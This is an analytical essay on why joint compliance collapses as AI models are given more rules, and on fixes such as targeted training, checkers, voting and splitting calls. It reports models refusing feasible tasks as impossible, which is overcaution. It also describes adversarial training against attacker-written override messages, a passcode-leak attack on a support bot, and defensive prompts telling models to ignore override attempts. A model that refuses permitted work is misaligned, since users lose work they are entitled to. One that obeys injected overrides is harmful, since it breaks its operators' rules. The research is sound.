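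The conclusion applies to what a model can write unaided. Vasileva notes that outside software can enforce some rules, for example by blocking output that would break a required format, but leaves open how far this could raise the limit. The 22-point gain from retries is smaller than independent attempts would have produced, but it would still be valuable to an organisation with a program that could pick out the one compliant response.

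### Difficult rules, short outputs and older models

Many of the 36 rule types resemble puzzles more than company policy. One requires a text to state its own word count correctly, and models did this only 22 percent of the time when it was their only rule. Another requires the sentence lengths to form a palindrome, so that the first sentence is as long as the last, the second matches the second-to-last, and so on. Averaged over all types, models followed a single rule about 71 percent of the time.

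Vasileva deliberately made the rules difficult, trying each type on three models and adjusting its settings so that they would pass it 20 to 80 percent of the time. The policy was to reject types that stayed above 95 percent or below 5, but some easy ones remain in the final set, including a ban on digits, which models followed 99 percent of the time when it was the only rule. The range from 95 to 99 percent is still hardly tested, because only GPT-5.5 started there, and it fell to 92.9 percent by the third rule. The airline therefore cannot tell from these results whether a model that follows ordinary rules 99 percent of the time will keep doing so with 100 of them.

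Vasileva replies by dividing the prompts at each list length into three groups by the average difficulty of their rules. With one rule, models passed 94 percent of the easiest prompts and 44 percent of the hardest, yet joint compliance in both groups fell to about 1.5 percent somewhere between 9 and 12 rules. If the difficulty of the rules caused the collapse, it should have come at longer lists in the easiest group.

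This reply is weaker than it looks, because even an "easy" prompt with 12 rules nearly always includes some hard ones. With one rule, the easiest third of prompts contains only the easiest types, but a prompt with 12 rules uses a third of all the types. Models passed each of four types (exact word count, exact character count, the palindrome and the self-count) at most 15 percent of the time overall. If prompts were random draws, 82 percent of those with 12 rules would include at least one of the four, and a single rule passed 15 percent of the time limits joint compliance to 15 percent, however well models follow the others. Vasileva also shows that average difficulty does not rise with the number of rules, which eliminates one alternative explanation but not this one. A better check would use only types that models almost never fail when given alone.

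A second objection is that most models had only 4,096 tokens for their reasoning and answer. Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384, and would have ranked tenth instead of second without the larger budget. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 50 percent rule count rose from 3 to 5 when only its token budget was increased. Vasileva argues that a larger budget reveals a capacity the model already had, and that running out of space or omitting the required answer tags is itself a failure to follow instructions. The distinction matters little to an organisation choosing a model, because it can pay for a larger budget, and nobody knows how high the other models would have scored with one.

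Some recorded failures were refusals to attempt the task. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused in about half of the feasible prompts they failed, often judging the task impossible, whereas GPT-5.5 refused in 17 percent of such cases. The checkers also made mistakes. Vasileva corrected several before the final analysis, but about 27 percent of the failures she sampled for a rule on ordering items were correct answers that the checker had wrongly failed. Other mistakes favoured the models. In 82 percent of the responses that passed a rule requiring blocks of code, the blocks were empty. Correcting for these problems would not turn a 1.4 percent success rate into a high one, but they make the counts for individual models less exact than they appear.

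The models are also no longer the newest. Anthropic alone has since released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Vasileva's results give little support for a fixed ceiling on how many rules a model can track, which would let pessimists discount these releases. The 50 percent rule count is 2 for GPT-5.2, 3 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 7 for GPT-5.5. She does observe that five or six rules is close to common estimates of human working memory, but she doesn't claim a shared cause. However, Eliav tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on longer lists, and neither produced a perfect response at 80 rules.

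### Whether rule sets grow as models improve

Even a model with a much higher limit could remain unreliable if organisations kept adding rules. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect rule sets to keep growing: people use models for more and more purposes and get better at writing elaborate prompts. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of the system prompts of AI products, found that average length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 in 2025, while the average number of instructions protecting the user rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Part of the increase may reflect a different mix of products.

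Attempts to shorten rule sets often work only temporarily. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) follows the rules for coding agents in one project over 41 days. When the main file reached 3,543 words, the maintainer capped its length, and rules moved into other files. Total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. The maintainer then cut it by 32 percent, but it grew by 27 percent before the end of the period. In the project histories Chakrabarti traced, developers who rewrote a whole file typically removed 73 percent of its instructions, and the file then grew faster than before.

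Instruction sets have grown over time, but Chakrabarti's experiment with models as maintainers comes closer to showing that better models cause the growth. Three Anthropic models each spent 15 rounds revising prompts for the same tasks, with only incomplete feedback about which requirements the output had missed. Without notes on why each instruction existed, the small model Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference prompt, Sonnet 5 with 3.1 times as many, and Opus 5, the most capable, with 6.7 times as many. Haiku 4.5, which carried out the tasks in every case, met 45 percent of the requirements with Opus 5's prompts, only slightly more than the 41 percent it met with its own. The experiment was run only once. Notes roughly halved the length of Opus 5's prompts, so such growth depends partly on how people and models maintain their rules.

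Other evidence suggests that rule sets do not always grow. Sun and colleagues found in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) that most rule files for the code editor Cursor never changed after developers introduced them, and that the updates they did see were small. The leaked Claude prompts collected by Patsakis and colleagues grew from 14,190 words for Opus 4.6 to 21,177 for Opus 4.7 and 24,784 for Opus 4.8, but the one for Fable 5 has only 17,501. Much of that text describes tools, so a longer prompt does not necessarily contain more rules.

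The argument also requires rule sets to grow fast enough to cancel the gains in accuracy. Cutting the per-rule error rate by a factor of about 2.6 would offset an increase from 15.0 to 38.4 instructions. With six rules in Vasileva's test, GPT-5.2 failed 64 percent of its checks and GPT-5.5 failed 14 percent, a reduction by a factor of 4.5. Fewer refusals account for some of that improvement, and a comparison of two models on artificial rules is weak evidence of the long-term trend.

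## The case that accuracy gains will outrun compounding

Optimists about large rule sets use the same arithmetic as pessimists. Each time the per-rule error rate halves, a model can follow twice as many rules at the same level of joint compliance. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, that number grows exponentially, and the model would stay unreliable only if organisations also lengthened their rule lists exponentially.

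The user-protecting instructions in the AISPA audit grew for a while at a rate that doubles them about every nine months, and error rates would have to halve as quickly to keep up. Many lists are fairly short, however. The median instruction file in Chakrabarti's project histories ended with 39 instructions, which would require per-rule compliance of 99.73 percent to reach 90 percent joint compliance. The optimistic case depends on how quickly models are approaching that level of per-rule compliance.

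### How long the halvings would take

Going from 95 to 99 percent compliance requires halving the error rate 2.3 times (log₂ 5), and going from 99 to 99.9 percent requires halving it another 3.3 times (log₂ 10). If the error rate halves at a steady pace, the second improvement takes over 40 percent longer than the first.

The table shows the year a model that follows each rule 95 percent of the time in December 2026 would reach three higher compliance rates. The starting point and the halving times are assumptions. Seven months is roughly how long it has taken for the tasks AI agents can complete to double in length, but rule-following may improve faster or slower.

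| Assumed halving time | 99 percent | 99.9 percent | 99.99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 12 months | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 24 months | 2031 | 2038 | 2044 |

The middle column is the most relevant to the airline with 100 rules, since 99.9 percent compliance per rule gives it about 90 percent joint compliance. The airline would reach that level in 2030 or 2038, depending on the assumed halving time. If its model already follows each rule 99 percent of the time, the dates in the top row would come 16 months earlier and those in the bottom row more than four and a half years earlier.

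A growing list delays these dates. With 100 rules and 95 percent compliance on each, the airline's model averages five violations per response. To reach 90 percent joint compliance, that average must fall to about 0.105, which means halving it 5.6 times. If the error rate halves every year and the list stays at 100 rules, this takes 5.6 years. If the list doubles every two years, its growth cancels half of each year's progress and it takes 11 years, and if the list doubles every year, the airline never reaches 90 percent.

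The projection also assumes that all rules improve together. If compliance with one rule stopped improving, it would cap joint compliance however much the others improved. A minimum error rate on every rule would limit joint compliance more, because its effect compounds as the list grows.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

The most striking evidence of rapid improvement comes from IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). The model has to write a business report that contains every word on a list, and each word counts as one rule. The lists run from 10 to 500 words, drawn from the annual filings of US companies. A program searches the report for the exact words, so "accountable" does not count if the list has "accountability". Twenty models each wrote five reports for each list length. When a model refused,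 wrote an incoherent report or just printed the list, the testers asked again, so the scores are slightly higher than a single attempt would give.

With 500 words, the best model included 68 percent of them. Accuracy declined in three different ways as the lists grew:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason before they answer, stayed close to perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined faster and became less consistent from run to run.
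- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a roughly constant rate.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and levelled off at a low rate (7 to 15 percent for models of this kind).

Even in the near-perfect range, joint compliance is not high. If a model included each required word 99 percent of the time and its misses were independent, 78 percent of reports requiring 150 words would lack at least one. But when a model does well up to a threshold, optimists can make a clear forecast that later models will raise the threshold.

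Later models did better on the test, according to Arize's spring 2026 re-run, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Arize sells software for evaluating AI systems and advertises it in the same article. It first repeated the original test on three models from 2025, and its results were within 3 percentage points of the published ones for short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models then included all 500 words, so Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits.

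The four newer models failed in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when lists reached about 750 words, and it missed nearly half of them by 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words at 5,000. It also often refused to write the report, apparently because chance combinations of words triggered a safety filter, so Arize had to remove suspicious words and retry many times. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on lists of up to 5,000 words, but on longer ones it sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote almost no report. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. With very long lists, it sometimes stopped partway and replied that the request was impractical.

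Arize puts the overall gain at about tenfold in a year, from a limit of 200 to 300 words to one of about 2,000. That is 3.3 doublings, or one every three and a half months. Improvement at a fixed length was even faster. If "100 percent" at 500 words means at least 99.5, the lowest error rate fell from 32 percent to 0.5 percent or less, at least six halvings in the ten months between the two publications. That rate is a poor basis for forecasts, however, because a model's errors at 500 words almost disappear once its threshold passes that length. The error rate there can therefore drop suddenly even if the threshold rises at a moderate pace.

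The results are weaker evidence that a model can follow every instruction at once. A model that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words still misses about 50, and if it misses them independently, the chance of a complete report is less than one in a billion trillion. For half of its reports to be complete, it could miss at most about one word in 7,200. The average also doesn't show whether the misses were concentrated in a few reports. Finding out would require re-scoring the individual outputs.

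The result at 500 words is more relevant because a report that contains all 500 is a joint success, but it rests on very few reports. Arize mentions five tries per length for the older models and gives no figure for the newer ones. GPT-5.5's entire evaluation took 92 calls, spread over many list lengths. If a model succeeds five times out of five, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its joint compliance is above 55 percent (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). Rounding could also make a 99.5 percent average appear as 100 percent, even if the model missed two or three words in every report.

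Rules that only require including a word are also about as simple as rules can be. GPT-5.5 managed 500 of them, but in Vasileva's tests its joint compliance fell below half with only seven rules, many of which required counting or planning. Jaroslawicz and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other kinds of instruction. Arize likewise treats its results as evidence, but not proof, that long instruction files are workable. No published re-run appears to cover the models released since.

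### Training models to follow rules

Better models do not automatically follow rules better. Scores on IFBench, a test from the research institute Ai2, have risen slowly and unevenly (Ai2, 2026). IFBench takes prompts from real user conversations and adds several rules to each. Some rules are simple, such as including a keyword, and others are awkward, such as never using consecutive words that start with the same letter. Grok 4.20 had the top score in May 2026, at 82.9 percent. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3 and 58.6 percent, although one of them, Opus 4.7, was near the top of a broader index of ability.

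On this test GPT-5.4 scored 73.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9 percent, so the error rate fell by less than a tenth. On Vasileva's prompts with six rules, the failure rate fell from 60 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro to 14 percent for GPT-5.5, or about two halvings. The comparison is rough, since Vasileva tested the Pro version of GPT-5.4 and some of its failures were refusals. Still, the two improvements differ too much for a single halving time to fit all kinds of rules.

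Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that uses IFBench, told Ai2 that developers put much of their training effort into coding and tool use, where progress tends to improve other abilities too. He said that instruction following overlaps little with either and rarely improves as a by-product. This gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that developers have not yet tried as hard as they could to improve instruction following.

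Reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards is one way to train a model directly on rules. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The programs can be the same kind of checkers that testers use to measure compliance. They score more consistently than a model judge, which leaves the model fewer ways to earn a reward without following the rule.

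In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used this method at OpenAI to train a model on which instructions take priority when they conflict. The model should follow the system prompt first, then the developer's message, then the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns. This matters to the airline because a customer may ask its model to ignore a rule, and a web page or email that the model opens may contain its own instructions.

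Each training task has a high-priority rule, such as "Output must be valid JSON", and a program to check it. A second model, the attacker, writes a lower-priority message meant to make the model being trained break the rule. The attacker can test drafts against the current model and revise them, so the attacks get harder as training proceeds. Some tasks combine two to six rules. Others make a harmless request look forbidden and count a refusal as a failure, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

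After the team trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model, its average score on 16 benchmarks of instruction priority rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. This cut the error rate from 15.9 to 5.9 percent, or 1.4 halvings. On System IFEval, an outside benchmark, compliance rose from 92 to 96 percent, which is one halving of the error rate. Compliance against human attackers who adapted their approach rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. Scores on conflicts between the system prompt and the developer's message did not change.

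The training slightly lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with the older o1, from 71 to 66 percent, and its score for whether users would like its style, from 0.46 to 0.40. The tasks combined no more than six rules, and Guo and colleagues deliberately kept each one simple so that the difficulty lay in the conflict. The experiment shows that one round of targeted training can cut error rates by more than half, but it did not test whether a second or third round would do the same, or whether the gain would hold in a list of 100 rules.

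Newer and larger models already do better than the trained GPT-5-Mini on similar tests. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions and found overall compliance between 32.9 and 97.8 percent. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-5.2 followed the system prompt 90.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 98.3 percent of the time. The error rate fell by a factor of 5.4, slightly more than the fivefold drop needed to go from 95 to 99 percent compliance.

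Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent on the 1,824 scenarios in which a tool's output contained the conflicting instruction. That would put its error rate below about 0.16 percent if the scenarios were independent, but they are variations on 28 types of rule, so the evidence is weaker than that. It scored only 93.1 percent when the conflicting instruction came from the user.

McCauley and colleagues also found that wording can matter as much as training. They compared plainly stated system rules with versions that told the model to ignore attempts to override them. Average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent, cutting the error rate by about two thirds. In a third version, they also required the model to give a scripted refusal, and the score dropped to 85.0 percent. That drop may simply reflect the added requirement, since a response passed only if the model both obeyed the original rule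 and used the script.

### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers can work through a list of rules item by item and correct its draft. Most of the strongest models in IFScale reasoned before answering, although DeepSeek-R1 did too and included only 30.9 percent of 500 required words. Reasoning also takes time, and when the list grew from 10 to 250 words, o3's response time rose from 26 seconds to 220, and the smaller o4-mini's from 12 seconds to 436. An airline could accept that delay when answering a written complaint but not in a live chat.

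Sinha and colleagues isolated one reason why reasoning helps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B got almost every first step right, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better but were still sensitive to planted errors. Planted errors did not affect the versions of Qwen3 that reason, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

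If rule violations work the same way, a model that breaks a rule early in a conversation becomes more likely to break others later, and reasoning would remove that source of error. This remains a guess, because the experiment tested sums rather than rule-following.

Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in one response. When answering directly, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, managed more than 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. Under the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99 percent accuracy per step and Claude's to 99.95. These figures show that models can reach the accuracy large rule sets need within one response, at least on very simple operations. But the test scored only the final total, so GPT-5 may have made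 mistakes along the way and corrected them.

### The precedent of long tasks

Researchers have already had a similar argument about long outputs. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said that models which write one token after another are "doomed". He assumed that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is the product rule applied to tokens instead of rules. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he made the same case again in September 2025.

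Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and points out that it assumes every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the independence assumption, since a model reads its own earlier output as it writes. It adds that sampling several answers and taking the most common one often improves accuracy, which would be surprising if errors built up uniformly in every answer.

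LeCun's argument has done badly as a practical forecast. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, a model would finish GPT-5's 2,176 additions without a mistake only 11 percent of the time, yet GPT-5 reached the right total in at least 80 percent of attempts. This result doesn't contradict the formula, which doesn't specify a value for e. Very long outputs succeed if the error rate is small enough or the model corrects enough of its mistakes. LeCun's argument depends on the error rate not continuing to fall, and the formula gives no reason why it would stop. Pessimists about rule sets would also have to show either that the error rate can't keep falling or that the lists will grow quickly enough to offset the gains.

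The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's 50 percent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that this horizon doubles every 207 days. A review of the paper puts the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, the same as with the earlier tasks.

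Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent may have the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If so, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is a half-life. If the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months.

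In this model, a stricter success target shortens the horizon just as it reduces rule counts, so the horizon for 99 percent success is about one seventieth of the 50 percent horizon. Ord calculates that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about two more years, which matches the gap between columns in the top row of the projection above.

The trend in horizons has held up better than the half-life model. That model assumes a constant failure rate, which would make an agent's 80 percent horizon about a third of its 50 percent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a newer analysis in which the risk of failure appears to fall as a task proceeds. If so, agents do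 better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones.

With the typical shape parameter in that analysis, 0.6 (1 would mean a constant failure rate), the 99 percent horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50 percent horizon, compared with 1/70 under the half-life model. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about half a minute, rather than almost nine minutes. A different curve that fits METR's data equally well gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer than the 0.6 curve does. Ord concludes that horizons at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain".

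The measurements so far are inconclusive. The 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50 percent horizon, as would happen if the failure rate were halving steadily. But reliable rule sets need success rates of at least 95 percent, and METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at that level with any confidence. The trend at 50 percent may not continue there.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we cannot tell from the curves whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others. Most early failures then come from the hard tasks, so the average risk seems to fall over time. A risk that rises during each task can produce the same curve.

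In four experiments, Zhao had two reasoning models do the same task at two lengths. When the prompt asked for twice as many steps, the models were on average less accurate on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of data that the longer version required. This resembles the load effect that Vasileva found for rules. Zhao's result weakens the optimists' analogy, because an error rate measured on a short task underestimates the error rate on a long one.

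Agents on long tasks also have the advantage of feedback on their mistakes, which a model with a list of rules often lacks. METR's researchers found that newer agents had become much better at adapting to their mistakes, but still struggled where they got no clear feedback. When a program crashes, the agent gets an error message, but when the airline's model promises a refund it has no authority to give, the conversation continues with no sign of the mistake.

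## The case that reliability must come from checking, repair or shorter rule sets

A checker can catch mistakes that the airline's model has no sign of having made. If a program or a second model reads each reply before the customer does and spots the unauthorised promise of a refund, the system can remove it. Builders who favour this approach need the whole system, rather than the model in a single pass, to follow each rule 99.9 percent of the time, or they need so few rules in force that a lower rate is enough.

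A single mistake can be expensive enough to justify extra checking. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer in error. Watts and Sokol (2026) cite the case in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* as a reason to catch such errors before they leave the system.

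### How much checking and repair must achieve

Suppose the model breaks a rule in a share q of checks. A checker catches a share c of the violations, and a repair step fixes a share s of those it catches. Together they remove a share c × s of all violations, so the error rate falls to:

q(1 − cs)

Raising compliance from 95 to 99 percent requires eliminating 80 percent of violations, and reaching 99.9 percent requires eliminating 98 percent. A checker that catches 90 percent of violations, paired with a repair step that fixes 90 percent of those, eliminates 81 percent. That is just enough for 99 percent compliance, but 99.9 percent would require the checker and the repair step to each succeed about 99 percent of the time.

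The table shows joint compliance for the airline's 100 rules, assuming independent violations.

| Share of violations removed (cs) | Model starts at 95% per rule | Model starts at 99% per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 36.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 60.6 |
| 0.8 | 36.6 | 81.9 |
| 0.9 | 60.6 | 90.5 |
| 0.98 | 90.5 | 98.0 |

Checking is much easier with a better model. To produce nine clean responses in ten, a system must remove 98 percent of violations if its model follows each rule 95 percent of the time, but only 90 percent if its model follows each rule 99 percent of the time.

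Repeating the repair raises s but not c. A violation that the checker cannot recognise survives every round, so the error rate never falls below q(1 − c). Repairs can also introduce new violations. If each attempted repair creates r of them on average, the remaining error rate is q(1 − cs + cr). With c and s at 90 percent and one new violation for every ten attempted repairs, the system cuts violations by 72 percent instead of 81. A repair step that rewrites the whole reply is especially risky, because the new text has to satisfy all 100 rules again.

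### False alarms compound too

If a checker wrongly flags 1 percent of the rules a response has followed, then with 100 rules it will flag 63 percent of fully compliant responses, because the chance of no false alarm is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To flag no more than 10 percent of these responses, it could make a false alarm on only about one rule in 950. The model would need the same per-rule accuracy to follow all 100 rules 90 percent of the time.

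The amount of extra work checking creates depends on what the system does with a flagged response. Suppose the airline's model follows each rule 99 percent of the time, the checker catches 90 percent of violations, and the system replaces every flagged draft with a new one. If drafts were independent, 90 percent of the replies that reached customers would follow every rule, up from 36.6 percent. The system would write about 2.5 drafts per reply if the checker raised no false alarms, and 6.7 if it raised them at a rate of 1 percent per rule. The additional drafts caused by false alarms would not improve quality. The real number of drafts would probably be higher, since Vasileva found that repeated attempts at one prompt tend to break the same rules.

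If the flagged responses go to staff instead, a larger share of the alarms they review will be false as the model improves. At 95 percent compliance, 1,000 responses a day contain 5,000 violations, and the same checker raises 4,500 correct alarms and 950 false ones. At 99.9 percent, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Staff may well stop reading alarms carefully when eleven in twelve are false.

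### Rules that software can enforce

Programs avoid most of this trouble when a rule has an exact test. A word counter makes no random errors, and code can often block a violation. The airline's booking software can block a flight change until the customer has clicked "yes" and reject a second tool call while the first is running. The model may still attempt either action, but the attempt has no effect.

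Constrained decoding applies the same idea while the model writes. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software sets the probability to zero for any token that would break a formal pattern, such as the syntax of the data format JSON, and the model chooses among the rest. The output then fits the pattern unless it reaches its length limit before it is complete. The method does not check meaning, so a correctly formatted refund record can still contain the wrong amount.

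When software enforces a rule, the model's compliance rate for that rule no longer reduces joint compliance. If code enforces 40 of the airline's 100 rules and the model follows each of the other 60 rules 99 percent of the time, joint compliance rises from 36.6 to 54.7 percent. To reach 90 percent, code would have to enforce 90 of the 100 rules.

It is unclear how many rules in working files have an exact test. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, collected 3,200 instructions from real project files. So that a program could score them, they had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrite 2,560 as instructions about the words in a response, and they left the other 640 out of the score. The need for rewriting probably overstates how hard the original rules are to test, because many instructions for coding agents concern actions, such as running the tests after every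 edit, which a program could check in a log.

### Voting checkers and fresh drafts

For rules without an exact test, the checker has to be a model, and one model's verdict may be too unreliable. Watts and Sokol therefore use several checkers in a method they call repeated checking with regeneration. A generator writes a response, and n checkers, usually copies of one model, judge it separately. Their verdicts differ because each involves some randomness. If at least k checkers approve, the system returns the response. Otherwise the generator writes a new one and the checkers vote again.

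Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let p_b and p_g be the chances that a bad draft and a good draft win the vote. The share of released responses that are bad is then:

b × p_b ÷ (b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g)

Voting widens the gap between p_b and p_g. A checker that approves 73 percent of good drafts and 21 percent of bad ones is poor on its own. But if six such checkers vote independently and a draft needs at least three approvals to pass, 95 percent of good drafts pass and only 11 percent of bad ones do.

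Those approval rates come from the first of two experiments. GPT-4o mini solved a maths problem, then faced a scripted customer-style rebuttal insisting on a wrong answer. It gave in or otherwise answered wrongly in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6 percent of 1,000 released answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the second experiment, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a passcode secret from a user with a prepared attack. It leaked the code in 22 percent of unchecked replies and 3.2 percent of checked ones. The checkers rejected 137 drafts, only one of them wrongly.

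Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their formula reproduces their predictions only with a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, it predicts a failure rate of 3.7 percent for the maths problem, instead of 15.5 percent, and a cost nearly nine times the base cost.

Watts and Sokol also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises. On their more cautious estimates, each tenfold reduction adds 9.9 times the cost of an unchecked response in the first task and 13.4 times in the second. If that trend continued, failures would fall to one in a trillion at 109 and 160 times the cost of an unchecked response. That extrapolation is too uncertain to plan around, because the proof requires that some good response win approval more often than every bad one, and they concede that no tester can guarantee this when there are so many possible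 responses. A bad response that passes the checks but happens not to appear in a sample of 100 or fewer drafts would break the trend without warning.

The measured reductions, by factors of four and seven, are more useful to the airline. They came from old models, and newer checkers may do better. But each experiment tested only one requirement, and the airline's checkers would have to cover 100.

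### Judges that overlook violations in long rule sets

The cheapest way to check 100 rules is to give a model judge the whole list and ask whether a response breaks any of them. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether this verdict agrees with the judge's verdicts when it checks each rule separately. The Princeton team ran six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations between people and AI models. They used 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave.

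In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI model recommends trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but when given all 57 rules it replied, "I don't see major violations". In another conversation, shown by Liao and colleagues, an AI model urges a tipsy passenger to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B judged this a possible encouragement of illegal behaviour when given only that rule, but safe when given the full set.

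Liao and colleagues had judges give verdicts of "yes", "unsure" or "no" on rules separately and as a set. They call a judge inconsistent on a conversation when its verdict on the set differs from the most severe of its separate verdicts. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations when given two rules, and on 40 to 80 percent when given all 57. Depending on the judge, 65 to 79 percent of rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as being concise or warm, but judges also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, including one on preventing imminent harm.

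When the judges had to write a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual verdicts. But the individual verdicts changed when the other rules were present, so combining verdicts badly was not the judges' only problem.

This is serious for anyone who relies on one call to check a long list, because a lower catch rate c raises the lowest failure rate the whole system can reach. But the experiment measured disagreement, not accuracy, because the Model Spec has no answer key. Some of the disagreement may come from false alarms in the separate calls. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of rules when it sees them alone would object to 2 percent of flawless responses under two rules and 44 percent under 57, so disagreement would grow with the list even if the judge made no mistakes with the full set. A judge asked only whether a reply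 is creative may also fault it more readily than a sensible reader would. Still, the melatonin and driving cases look like real misses, and Liao and colleagues cite other work in which separate calls gave better results than a single call.

They tried three remedies:

- *Prompting.* Forcing the judge to go through every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two, among them Claude Haiku 5.5.
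- *Training.* They rewarded the judge Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full set matched what its separate verdicts implied. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. The trained judge changed 36.4 percent of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7 percent of those on individual rules.
- *Rewriting the rules.* Their program RuleForge sets one model to revise the rules and another to search for conversations that the revised rules leave ambiguous. The two best versions made 17.8 and 21.4 percent of conversations consistent that had not been, and made 4.0 percent inconsistent. Both versions added explicit priorities and exemptions.

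Training of this kind makes the judge consistent with its own separate verdicts, so it would also teach the judge to repeat any false alarms in them. The gains from rewriting suggest that the rules themselves caused part of the problem, since they had no stated order of priority in the main test. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness, that a judge's scores shift with the wording of the prompt. It locks the scoring criteria in advance and ties each score to evidence.

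Checking each rule in its own call avoids the interference altogether. For the airline, that means 100,000 calls a day for 1,000 responses, and false alarms compound across the 100 verdicts on each response. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent per rule, the system flags about 63 percent of clean responses. Deciding each rule by a majority of three independent votes reduces the per-rule rate to 0.03 percent and the share of clean responses flagged to about 3 percent. However, voting triples the number of calls, and votes from copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

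### Giving each call fewer rules

Builders can also split the work across several model calls, each with only the rules for its own step. One call might look up the booking, a second work out the refund and a third draft the reply. Splitting helps only if the model follows each rule more reliably when it has fewer to read. If compliance stays at 99 percent per rule, ten calls with ten rules each would succeed 90.4 percent of the time individually but 36.6 percent of the time together, the same as one call with all 100 rules. If the shorter lists raised per-rule compliance to 99.9 percent, all ten calls would succeed 90.5 percent of the time.

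Some rules are hard to split across calls because they apply to the whole reply, such as a word limit or a ban on contradicting an earlier promise. Each handover between calls can also introduce mistakes, since the call that drafts the reply receives only what the earlier calls passed on.

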